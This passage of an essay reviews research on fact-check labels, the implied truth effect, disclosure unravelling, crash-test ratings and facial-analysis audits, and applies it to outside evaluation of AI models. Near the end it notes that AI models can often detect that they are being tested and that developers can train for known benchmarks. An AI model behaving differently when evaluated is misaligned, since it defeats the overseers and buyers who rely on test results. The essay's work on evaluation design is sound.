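The right-hand column is lower because it includes activity from before the note appeared. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post reduced its total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took more than 47 hours reduced them by only 0.1%. These late notes were followed by 13.6% more new views and 27.0% more new replies than expected, perhaps because they drew attention to posts that people had stopped looking at. New likes still fell by 22.2%, so the extra attention does not seem to have brought more approval.

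Some of the patterns match the experimental results. Notes that a child of about ten could read were associated with a 47.4% fall in new reposts, compared with 38.8% for notes above a tenth-grade reading level. But clearer notes may appear on posts that are easier to debunk, so the wording may not explain the difference.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) studied 237,180 posts and found that a note reduced later reposts by 61.2% and had less effect on posts from influential accounts. This figure is higher than Slaughter and colleagues' partly because the study covered a longer period, in which the effect of notes grew. The two teams' estimates are close for the same months of 2023.

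The 2024 version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, reports that half of the displayed notes took more than 18.1 hours to appear, while a post with a note had typically received half of its first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours. Chuai and colleagues concluded that, because of this delay, notes were unlikely to have a meaningful effect on total reposts. This may explain why another analysis by the same researchers found no effect of Community Notes on engagement with misinformation, a result that *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) calls curious.

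Field evidence on Meta's professional fact-checkers is scarcer. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cage, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) covers the 18-month French study of claims that Agence France-Presse checked or left aside. Fact-checking reduced the circulation of false stories on Facebook by about 8%, and the whole effect came from stories rated "False".

That is far below the 80% cut in future views that Facebook claimed in 2018. But Facebook's figure covered only rated posts, and a story also circulates in posts that are never labeled.

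### Separating the label from the demotion

When a fact-checker rates a post false, Meta labels it, shows it to fewer people and notifies the person who posted it. Any of these could reduce sharing. Indicator reports that Meta has not disclosed exactly how it reduces distribution, and that part of the effect in the French study may come from users' own behaviour. The finding that only "False" ratings mattered does not show which action was responsible, because Meta gives "False" posts a blunter label than "Partly False" ones and also reduces their distribution more.

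Deleting a post also stops it from spreading, whatever its readers think. In the French study, users deleted posts more than twice as often after a fact-check appeared. *From moderation to chaos* (Cazzamatta, 2026) examined what platforms did after Meta's partners in Europe and Latin America published 2,053 debunking articles, and found deletion in about 30% of cases.

Data from X make it possible to roughly separate the effect of notes on sharing from their effect on views. After a note appeared, posts received 13.5% fewer new views but 46.1% fewer new reposts, or about 38% fewer reposts per new view. Most of the fall in reposts therefore came from people who saw the post and chose not to share it. X's own randomised test, cited by Slaughter and colleagues, found that notes made individual users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. Fewer reposts in turn mean that fewer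 people see the post, an effect that a survey experiment cannot capture.

A user may stop reposting a claim out of embarrassment but still believe it, so a drop in reposts doesn't show that beliefs have changed. Reduced distribution by itself also seems to have little effect on beliefs. In a field experiment published in July 2026, researchers cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months in the feeds of more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users. They found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026). The experiment tested demotion rather than labels, since it did not attach warnings to particular claims.

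Meta could separate the effects by labelling the post without demoting it for one random group of users, and demoting it without a label for another. Outsiders can't run that test. Until Meta does, the survey results are the best estimate of how its labels affect belief, though they are probably too high for everyday scrolling. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*. They showed advertisements to 967,640 Twitter users. Some saw a video about emotional manipulation that had worked in earlier tests, but it did not improve what people shared.

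### Why a long report reaches fewer readers

The labels that changed sharing appeared beside the post while the reader was deciding what to do with it. Readers could understand them in seconds and act on them just by not sharing the post. Fact-checkers reach far fewer people through their own websites. Chuai and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which more than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking website.

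Most AI evaluations are more like those websites than like labels. METR publishes its findings on its own site, in reports that can take hours to read, and people using a chatbot see no sign of them. Even a user who had read the *Frontier Risk Report* could do little about its warning of rogue deployments, because closing the chatbot would not make one less likely.

The timing also differs, because a Facebook user decides whether to share a post within moments of seeing it, while a hospital employee who drafts letters with a chatbot usually had no part in choosing the model. A manager may have signed the contract months earlier. A warning on the employee's screen could still help with flaws they can guard against. If the model tends to invent drug doses, for example, the employee can check each dose before sending the letter. The evaluator would need the developer's or the hospital's cooperation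 to put the warning there, just as fact-checkers needed Facebook's.

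## What people infer when something carries no label

Most false posts never get a warning label, and most AI models never get a published outside evaluation. People still draw conclusions when these are missing. Once readers know that a platform labels false posts, some assume that a post without a label has passed a check. The *implied truth effect* occurs when labeling some false items makes people more likely to believe the false items without labels.

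### Two experiments on unlabelled headlines

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues named the effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) and tested it in two online experiments with Americans. In the first, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 of them false. A control group saw no labels. Everyone else saw six of the false headlines tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", the wording Facebook was using at the time.

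On ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the tag lowered a headline's rating by 0.032. Untagged headlines, whether true or false, gained 0.011 compared with the control group. Both effects are small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the tag or didn't understand it. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

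The second experiment used a much more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants had all said they were willing to share political content on social media. Each saw 32 headlines, half false, and said whether they would consider sharing each one on Facebook. One group saw no stamps. Another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones. The researchers told participants that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and explained what the stamps in their group meant.

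| Share of headlines that participants would consider sharing | No stamps | FALSE stamps only | FALSE and TRUE stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only false headlines had stamps, sharing of the stamped headlines fell by 13.7 percentage points, but sharing of unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 points. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed that rise and brought sharing of unstamped false headlines slightly below the control group's level.

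In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% of participants said that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, even though they had been told in the instructions that some were unchecked. With both stamps in use, the figure fell to 16.0%.

The participants had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more, at least on average. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 20% of the unstamped headlines (four of 20) were false, compared with half of all headlines in the experiment. The same inference would be much less sound on a platform that checks few posts.

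Pennycook and colleagues warned that labels could do more harm than good if they reached fewer than a third of false headlines. This threshold follows from their second experiment, in which willingness to share fell by 13.7 points for labelled false headlines and rose by 6.4 points for unlabelled ones. At those rates, the two effects cancel out when 32% of false headlines carry a label. If only 14% were labelled, the share NewsGuard's researchers found in their sample of state propaganda, average willingness to share false headlines would rise by 3.6 points.

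That calculation probably exaggerates the harm on Facebook. It assumes that Facebook users trust unlabelled posts as much as study participants trusted unlabelled headlines just after researchers told them that 75% of headlines were checked. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller where people believe most headlines go unchecked.

### How overestimating coverage misleads readers

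Pennycook and colleagues also built a mathematical model of a reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. In their model, the reader always trusts an item somewhat more when it has no label, however many items they think get checked. A simplified version of the model shows how large the increase should be.

Suppose that a share p of all items is flawed, that readers think checkers examined a share q, and that a check catches a share d of the flaws. Checkers then label pqd of all items, which are the ones that are flawed, checked and caught. The unlabelled items make up the remaining 1 − pqd. Among them are the flawed items that nobody caught, which make up p − pqd, or p(1 − qd), of the total. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the chance that an unlabelled item is flawed:

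P(flawed | no label) = p(1 − qd) / (1 − pqd)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 items are flawed and checks catch 80% of flaws. A reader who thinks checkers examined half of the items expects them to have examined 150 flawed items and labelled 120, which would leave 180 flawed items among the 880 without a label, or 20.5%. If checkers actually examined only 5% of the items, they examined 15 flawed ones and labelled 12, so 288 of the 988 unlabelled items are flawed, or 29.1%.

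A missing label should therefore have lowered the reader's estimate by less than one point, from 30% to 29.1%. The reader lowered it by almost ten points because they reasoned correctly from an estimate of coverage that was ten times too high.

The formula assumes that checkers choose items at random and never label a sound one by mistake. Real checkers look for suspicious items, so q should be the share of flawed items they examine, which can be much higher than the share of all items they examine. A platform that checks one post in a thousand may still catch many of the worst hoaxes. Readers would need to know how checkers choose items and how much they check to work out what a missing label means.

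### Replications and labels on AI images

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same effect in a May 2017 survey of 2,994 Americans. Participants in the groups with tags saw six false headlines, four of them tagged "Disputed" or "Rated false" depending on the group. On a four-point scale, belief in the two untagged false headlines was 0.02 points higher in the "Disputed" group and 0.04 points higher in the "Rated false" group than among people who saw no tags. Neither difference was statistically significant.

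The first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues had found a rise of about 0.03 points on the same scale, and Clayton and colleagues conceded that their study was too imprecise to detect an effect that small, so their result was not really a failure to replicate. David Rand, a co-author of the two original experiments, told MIT News that his team "robustly" observed the effect. The evidence for headlines points in one direction, but the only clearly positive results here come from one team.

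More recent studies cover the labels that platforms put on AI-generated images, where the equivalent worry is that people will assume an unlabelled image is a real photograph. They would often be wrong. When Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such material, even the best platform did so inconsistently.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with images that AI had made or altered. Two groups saw a label on three of those six, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then judged whether the event in each picture had really happened. On a scale from 0 to 1, each label lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, roughly a fifth as much.

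This rise in trust was statistically significant for authentic photographs, where it was warranted. For unlabelled AI images, it was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The study was too small to show whether labelling some fakes makes people more likely to believe the rest.

Two other papers report different overall effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling only some of the AI content made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall change in how people judged unlabelled AI images. Its analysis suggests that labels on some images made the others look more authentic but also made participants more suspicious of images in general, and that these two effects cancelled out.

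Readers may also misunderstand what a label covers. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. The posts paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. The label "AI-Generated" describes only where an image came from, and either kind of image can accompany a true or false claim.

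Participants who saw labels were a little better than those who saw none at rejecting false claims that came with AI images. But they were also more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images and to doubt true claims that came with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people were relying on the label as a sign of truth. These results combine a group that saw only correct labels with a group in which a third of the posts were mislabelled.

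People don't always make this mistake. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labels reduced belief in true claims, whereas *It Works When It Works* found that they had no effect on whether people thought an image's content was true.

### When silence is bad news

Decades earlier, economists had reached almost the opposite conclusion about silence. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it to buyers.

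*Unravelling* is the prediction that all but the worst sellers will disclose their quality voluntarily, because buyers take silence as bad news. Suppose that quality runs from 1 to 5 and that each grade is equally common. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume an average grade of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by disclosing. The silent products are then the 1s, 2s and 3s, which average 2, so sellers with a 3 gain by disclosing too. That lowers the average of the silent products to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 disclose for the same reason. Buyers can then infer that any product without a disclosed grade is a 1.

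A missing label can be evidence of a flaw even if unravelling stops early. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 products are flawed, and that an evaluator offers to test all of them. If the makers of 80% of the sound products and 40% of the flawed ones accept, 140 sound products and 180 flawed ones go untested. About 56% of the untested products are then flawed, compared with 30% of all products.

People often fail to draw this conclusion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had pairs of people play a game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number and earned more for a more accurate guess. The first player earned more when the guess was high.

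Players mostly showed high numbers and hid low ones, as the theory predicts. But many guessers were not sceptical enough and guessed too high when they saw no number. Players with low numbers expected this, so it made sense for them to hide their numbers. Guessers became more sceptical after repeated feedback on the true numbers.

Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. Alan Mathios studied supermarket sales of salad dressing in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000). Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, the low-fat dressings carried them, but many of the fattier ones did not. Once the law required labels on all dressings, the fattiest lost market share. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the new labels should have made little difference.

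### What decides between the two inferences

What people can infer from a missing label depends most on who decided there would be no result. Fact-checkers choose which posts to examine, with no say from the people who wrote them, so a missing label mostly reflects the checkers' limited time. But a company that turns down a test may do so because of something it knows about its product.

Buyers also have to know that the company was offered a test. Suppose the evaluator had time to offer tests for only 100 of the 1,000 products, picked at random, and kept the refusals secret. Buyers would see 932 products without a result, of which 288, or 30.9%, would be flawed. They couldn't tell the 32 products whose makers refused from the 900 that were never offered a test, so they would learn almost nothing from a missing result.

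A refusal is also weaker evidence of a flaw when companies have innocent reasons for it. A test can expose trade secrets or take up engineers' time shortly before a launch. If makers of sound products declined as often as makers of flawed ones, flawed products would make up 30% of refusals, the same as their share of all products. Evaluators can make refusals more informative by keeping the test's burden on companies small and the confidentiality terms reasonable, because companies then have fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

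Buyers also learn from experience, but only if they find out what the seller didn't disclose. A hospital may never discover that a chatbot's hidden flaw contributed to a bad letter, so it gets little of the feedback that made the guessers in the laboratory more sceptical.

### Looking up an AI model and finding nothing

Someone who searches for an evaluation of an AI model may find none for very different reasons. The figures below again assume, for illustration, that 30% of products are flawed, a test catches 80% of flaws, and sound products always pass.

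| What happened before the silence | Chance that the product is flawed |
|---|---|
| Nobody offered to test it | 30% |
| An evaluator tested it, found nothing and did not publish | 7.9% |
| The company declined a test | 56% |
| The company suppressed a bad result | 100% |

The last figure is this high only because the example rules out false alarms and innocent reasons for suppressing a report. In practice, a company might block an accurate report to protect a trade secret, or block a report because it is inaccurate.

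For a little-known model, by far the most likely explanation is that nobody offered to test it, so the missing label should neither reassure nor worry a buyer. For a leading developer's newest model, a refusal or a suppressed report is more plausible, because evaluators want to test such models and have probably asked. Even then the buyer can't be sure, since METR sometimes skips releases for lack of capacity. But when no evaluator has complained about a famous developer, that may be a reason for customers to trust it less rather than more.

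METR let companies leave its 2026 pilot without public notice. This makes refusals even harder to spot, so a company that quit would have done little damage to its reputation.

Companies could also hire several evaluators and publish only the best report, withholding the rest. Suppose that each evaluator independently misses 20% of flawed products and that a company hires three. A flawed product then has a 49% chance of at least one pass. If every company did this, 17% of the products with a published pass would be flawed, compared with 7.9% if each company hired one evaluator and had to publish the report. Readers of a favourable report therefore need to know how many other evaluators the company hired.

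A published result can also mislead if readers take a test of one risk as general approval. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in each of five independent risk areas. The chance of at least one serious flaw is 41%. If a perfect test rules out a flaw in one area, the chance falls only to 34%, but a reader who just remembers that the model "passed its safety evaluation" may think the danger has gone.

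METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is open to this misreading because it did not cover the model's alignment. Participants in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues made a similar mistake when they inferred whether a claim was true from where an image came from. But they were members of the public judging social media posts. A procurement officer with a week to read a report should do better, though none of these experiments tested professional buyers.

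### Marks for passed checks

The remedy with the best experimental support is to mark items that passed a check as well as those that failed. An unmarked item is then one that nobody has checked. In the earlier example, its chance of being flawed is 30% whether checkers examined half of all items or 5%, so readers don't need to guess how many were checked. The model by Pennycook and colleagues predicts that marking both eliminates the implied truth effect, and it did in their second experiment.

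Meta has never quite tried this. Posts that its partners rate "True" get a link to the checker's article but no notice.

Pass marks harm true items that nobody has checked. In the experiment, "TRUE" stamps raised willingness to share the headlines that carried them by 5.1 points and lowered it for unstamped true headlines by 5.7. Three quarters of the true headlines had a stamp, so the net effect on true headlines was positive. If checkers could stamp only 5% of them and the effects stayed the same size, average willingness to share true headlines would fall by about five points. In AI, those harmed would include small developers who have sound models but can't interest an evaluator in testing them.

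A pass is also harder to justify for an AI model than for a headline, because an evaluator who finds no dangerous behaviour may have missed it. If tests caught 80% of flaws, 7.9% of products with a pass mark would still be flawed. The mark would have to specify the model version and expire when the model changes.

### A visible "not evaluated" status

A public register could list models and show which ones nobody has evaluated. This would correct the mistaken belief that someone has checked everything, without requiring evaluators to vouch for any model.

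None of these studies tested such a notice, but their results suggest that a single advance explanation would not be enough. Even after reading that some unstamped headlines had not been verified, more than a third of participants in the "FALSE" group believed that unstamped headlines had been. The status would probably work better next to the model's name, where buyers compare products.

The notice should also be specific. Clayton and colleagues tested a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on one Facebook had shown its users. It lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale and belief in true ones by 0.12. A general notice that many AI systems are untested might likewise make buyers suspicious of every model, including those evaluators have examined thoroughly.

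A register would need to reserve "not evaluated" for companies that no evaluator had tried to test. If it used the same label for companies that had refused a test, it would hide the refusals from buyers, who should worry about a refusal more than any other reason for a missing evaluation.

### Stated scope and published refusals

Evaluators already state the limits of their work, usually in the body of a long report. They could put the same information in the summary as a list of risks, including the ones they didn't test. The list for an imaginary model might read: "Hacking: tested in March on version 2, no serious problem found. Deception: not tested. Biological weapons: developer declined the test." A reader who saw only this list would be unlikely to mistake the hacking result for general approval.

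Some people would misread a label even if they were told what it meant. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants that the labels marked images that AI might have made, and many still used them to judge the claims. An empty row beside the word "deception" is harder to overlook than a sentence about limitations, but none of these studies compared the two.

Publishing refusals does the most to make unravelling possible. In the example with 100 offers, buyers who knew which 32 products' makers had declined would put the chance that any one of those products was flawed at 56% instead of 30.9%. Companies with sound products would then have a stronger reason to accept, and the remaining refusals would look even worse. For this to be fair, an evaluator would have to offer every company the same terms and publish them. Otherwise a company could reasonably say it had rejected a bad contract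 rather than the test.

This remedy can limit evaluators' access, because a company that fears having its refusal made public may decline even to discuss terms. An evaluator could reduce that fear by announcing only how many companies it invited, how many started and how many finished. Readers would learn whether any had dropped out, but they would then suspect every company missing from the report.

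Medical researchers faced a similar problem with drug trials whose disappointing results were never published. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required researchers who want to publish in its member journals to register a trial publicly before enrolling the first patient. Anyone can then see that a trial started and ask what happened to it. AI evaluators could register each assessment in the same way, naming the company, the model and the risks before they know the result. A company that agreed to the entry could still withdraw from the assessment or redact its secrets, but the public would be able to see that it had done so.

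## Whether being checked changes politicians, posters and firms

A fact-check can change what its target does next, even if few people read it. A politician who expects fact-checkers to catch a false claim may not make it. This is hard to study because fact-checkers choose whom to check. If they mostly pick politicians who say a lot of false things, a simple comparison of checked and unchecked politicians would suggest that fact-checking makes politicians less honest. The most convincing studies therefore make the choice of whom to check partly random.

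### Warning letters to American legislators

In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (2014), Nyhan and Reifler randomly divided 1,169 state legislators in nine US states into three groups before the November 2012 election. One group got three letters between August and October. The letters reminded them that an affiliate of the fact-checking site PolitiFact operated in their state, described how a bad rating could hurt their reputation and chances of re-election, and showed two examples of "pants on fire", PolitiFact's worst rating. A placebo group got letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and a control group got no letters.

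The researchers then counted how many legislators received a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse by Election Day. They also searched a news database for articles and blog posts that questioned a specific claim by a legislator.

| Outcome | Warned legislators | Placebo and control groups | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) | 0.125 |
| Accuracy questioned in the news database | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) | 0.042 |
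| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) | 0.028 |

The warning cut the combined rate by 55%, but only 27 legislators faced any criticism. If the warned legislators had faced it as often as the others, about 11 of them would have been criticized instead of five, so the result depends on about six people. The p-values are also one-sided, meaning they count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the combined p-value to 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The experiment is decent evidence that the threat of fact-checking deters politicians, but it is too small to estimate the size of the effect well.

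The legislators faced little risk of a bad rating. PolitiFact rated only 26 of the 1,169 during the study, and some of those ratings were favourable. The letters may have worked by drawing legislators' attention to this small risk or by reminding them that they ought to be truthful, but Nyhan and Reifler could not separate these explanations. They found no significant effect on PolitiFact ratings after the election, when the letters were older and legislators had less to lose.

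Warned legislators do not seem to have said less in public. They appeared in about as many news articles as the others and had about as many pages on their websites. They could have made fewer specific claims, but the researchers did not measure this.

### Random checks on Italian politicians

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, measured whether being checked changes politicians. They worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, and collected every public statement by 55 mid-ranking members of parliament that the main news agencies carried over 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one politician who had made an incorrect statement the week before, and then one of that politician's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a check the following Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. No politician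 was chosen twice, so ten were checked and 45 were not.

The researchers also ran video advertisements about each check in the two postcodes around the parliament. They wanted the other politicians to know about the checks too, so that any difference between the two groups would come from being checked and not just from hearing about fact-checking.

Before the checks began, the ten politicians made an average of 0.67 incorrect statements a week. After a check, that number fell by 0.38 relative to the comparison group, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect lasted up to eight weeks.

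Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because a politician picked after a bad week usually does better the next. To see how much, Mattozzi and colleagues reran the analysis 1,100 times as if other eligible politicians had been checked. These politicians also improved, but by less than half as much on average, and no rerun produced as large a fall as the real checks. When the researchers compared the checked politicians only with others who had been eligible that week, the fall was 0.27 statements, which is probably the better estimate.

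Ten is still a small number, and nine of the ten were populists, compared with just over half of the other 45. But Mattozzi and colleagues found similar results after adding a pilot and an observational study, for a total of 86 politicians, 20 of them checked.

The number of correct statements the checked politicians made hardly changed, so they did not replace false statements with true ones. They made about 6.5 fewer statements a week, down from 52, though the evidence for this drop is weaker. A larger share of their statements was too vague to verify. Voters may be better off if vague rhetoric persuades them less than false claims do, but it also gives them less to hold a politician to.

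Mattozzi and colleagues doubt that the politicians had simply made honest mistakes and learned from them. Politicians who had received a bad check in the previous year responded more strongly than the others, which would be surprising if checks worked mainly by teaching them the facts. The researchers suggest that each further bad check harms a politician's standing with voters, party leaders or future employers more than the last. But only two of the ten politicians had received a bad check in the previous year, so this explanation is still mostly a guess.

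A check on one politician had no detectable effect on colleagues in the same party or parliamentary committee.

### What people post after a correction

Ordinary Facebook users don't face elections, but they also seem to respond to being checked. Indicator reports that, for the French study of Agence France-Presse's checks, one of the researchers worked at the agency as a fact-checker and recorded details of 944 false narratives. Besides the fall in circulation and the rise in deletions, Cage and colleagues found that users whose posts appeared in fact-checked stories became less likely to share misinformation later.

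Meta penalises accounts that repeatedly post false material, so this does not isolate the effect of reputation. A page that earns money from advertising has reason to be careful after a bad rating even if its followers don't care. Deletions are also hard to interpret outside the French study. Cazzamatta, for example, could not tell whether Facebook or the original posters had removed the debunked content.

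A correction without penalties can lead people to share worse material. Mohsen Mosleh, Cameron Martel, Dean Eckles and David Rand (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, identified 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. Accounts run by the researchers replied publicly to the false posts with a link to a fact-checking website. Over the next 24 hours, the users' retweets were more partisan and more abusive, and the quality of the news sources they retweeted fell, though only by about 1%. The posts they wrote themselves did not change significantly. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that a public correction shifts people's attention from accuracy to the social conflict.

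The French and Twitter studies differ in several ways. A professional organisation corrected the Facebook users in the French study, who also risked penalties, while a stranger corrected the Twitter users, who did not. The Twitter study also measured behaviour in the first day after the correction, when people were most likely to be annoyed.

### Environmental ratings of companies

Companies have more to gain than most individuals from looking good to outsiders. KLD Research & Analytics, an American rating agency, graded companies on their environmental records for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible firms. It could not fine companies or order them to cut pollution.

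Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, predicted that a bad rating would most affect companies that could improve cheaply or expected to gain more from improving. They used an expansion in KLD's coverage to compare newly rated companies with others. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than companies with better ratings or none. The response was concentrated in heavily regulated industries and among companies that could improve cheaply.

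Some unrated companies also cut their toxic emissions as KLD rated more of their peers, perhaps because managers expected to be rated too. This happened only in highly regulated industries. KLD had no legal power, but a company that already deals with environmental regulators may worry that a bad rating will attract their attention. Part of the rating's influence may therefore have depended on the regulators' enforcement power.

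But companies that KLD rated favourably in the early 1990s performed worse afterwards, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022). Their managers may have decided that they could spend the effort elsewhere. An evaluator who publishes only an overall grade therefore puts pressure on low-rated companies but risks letting highly rated ones do less. Listing remaining weaknesses would give even a highly rated company something to fix.

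### Cars that were safer on one side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crash-tests cars and publishes ratings, but it cannot stop anyone from selling a car. In 2012 it introduced the "small overlap" test, in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. This resembles clipping a tree or a pole, and is hard to pass because the impact bypasses the car's main front structure.

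At first only about 10% of the vehicles got a good rating and 40% got a poor one. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating.

For *Small overlap gap* (2016), IIHS then crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating for its passenger side. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's passenger side than into its driver's side.

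This comparison is unusually good evidence that the test itself changed the cars. The same company designed both sides of each vehicle under the same safety laws, yet in several models the tested side was much stronger. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side, so some difference would exist without the test. But this bracing can't explain the whole difference, because in three of the seven SUVs the structure performed similarly on both sides.

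The manufacturers had not cheated. IIHS had encouraged them to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, because every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. But two of the SUVs that did much worse on the passenger side looked the same on both sides when engineers removed the bumper covers, so even an expert could not have found the weakness by looking.

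IIHS responded by rating the passenger side as well and counting the result towards its safety award. Ten of the 13 midsize cars in the first official group earned good ratings, according to *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*. By 2023 nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

The improvements also seem to have saved lives. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (IIHS, 2023) compared drivers in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver characteristics. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. This figure may overstate the benefit, because IIHS was judging its own programme and careful drivers may prefer highly rated cars. But the data covered all frontal crashes, so the benefit is probably larger in the kind of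 crash the test imitates.

### When exposure works, and whether AI developers fit

**The target has to care about the audience.** The legislators responded when an election was close, and carmakers sell to people who can compare ratings before they buy. Large AI developers care about business customers, investors and politicians, so they meet this condition when those groups can understand the findings. A developer that gives its models away and earns little from the people who read evaluations has less to lose.

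Improvement also has to be easy. A politician can simply drop a false claim, and carmakers sometimes strengthened a car by adding a few millimetres of material. Some repairs to AI systems are similarly easy, such as OpenAI's one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent. Retraining a model or postponing a launch costs far more, and concern for reputation alone is much less likely to make a company do either.

The target should expect further checks. A carmaker knows that its next design will probably face the same crash test. The Italian evidence complicates this, because a single check had an effect for weeks even though Pagella Politica rarely checked the same politician again soon. Still, a change that has to last for years probably needs repeated checks. Outsiders can keep testing an AI model that is on sale, but the company usually decides whether an evaluator can return to test an unreleased model or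 internal safeguards. The expectation of further checks is therefore weakest where some of the most serious risks are.

AI developers are furthest from meeting the last condition, that the target can't satisfy the measure superficially. Unlike a car in a crash test, many AI models can often detect that they are being tested, and a developer can train them for a benchmark it knows in advance. A developer can also become vaguer, as the Italian politicians did. If an evaluator catches a company breaking a precise safety promise, the company's easiest response may be to replace the promise with one that nobody can check.

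Evaluators can make superficial compliance harder by varying their tests and by looking where nobody has looked before, as IIHS did. Having several evaluators with different tests also helps. Two of the SUVs also did well on the passenger side when IIHS put them through an older test that uses 40% of the car's width. Its engineers were not surprised, because countries that drive on the left run similar tests on that side of the car. For the small overlap test, they noted, "we're the only organization conducting the test".

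## How AI developers have responded to public audits and scorecards

An AI developer that gets a bad public result may publish more about its product, get a better score next time, or make the product safer. Any of these can happen without the others. A company can publish a careful safety policy and then ignore it, and a model can pass a test it once failed while still behaving badly in situations the test doesn't cover. The evidence on how developers respond is fairly good for disclosure and test scores but poor for safer conduct.

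### Facial analysis before and after an audit

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), for which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women.

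Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies they audited. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
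| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini report that all three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The new versions were clearly better at this task on these pictures, but it is less certain that public naming caused the improvement. The first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, so they may also have improved, from an even worse start. The study covers only five companies, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose the named ones at random. They also sent the companies their results before publication, so the private warning may have prompted some of the work.

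Amazon's later results strengthen the case for naming companies in audits. *Actionable Auditing* named Amazon in 2019, and *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) retested Amazon's and Microsoft's systems on the same set of pictures. Both were right at least 93% of the time for each combination of gender and skin tone. But the technology might have improved in those years even without an audit.

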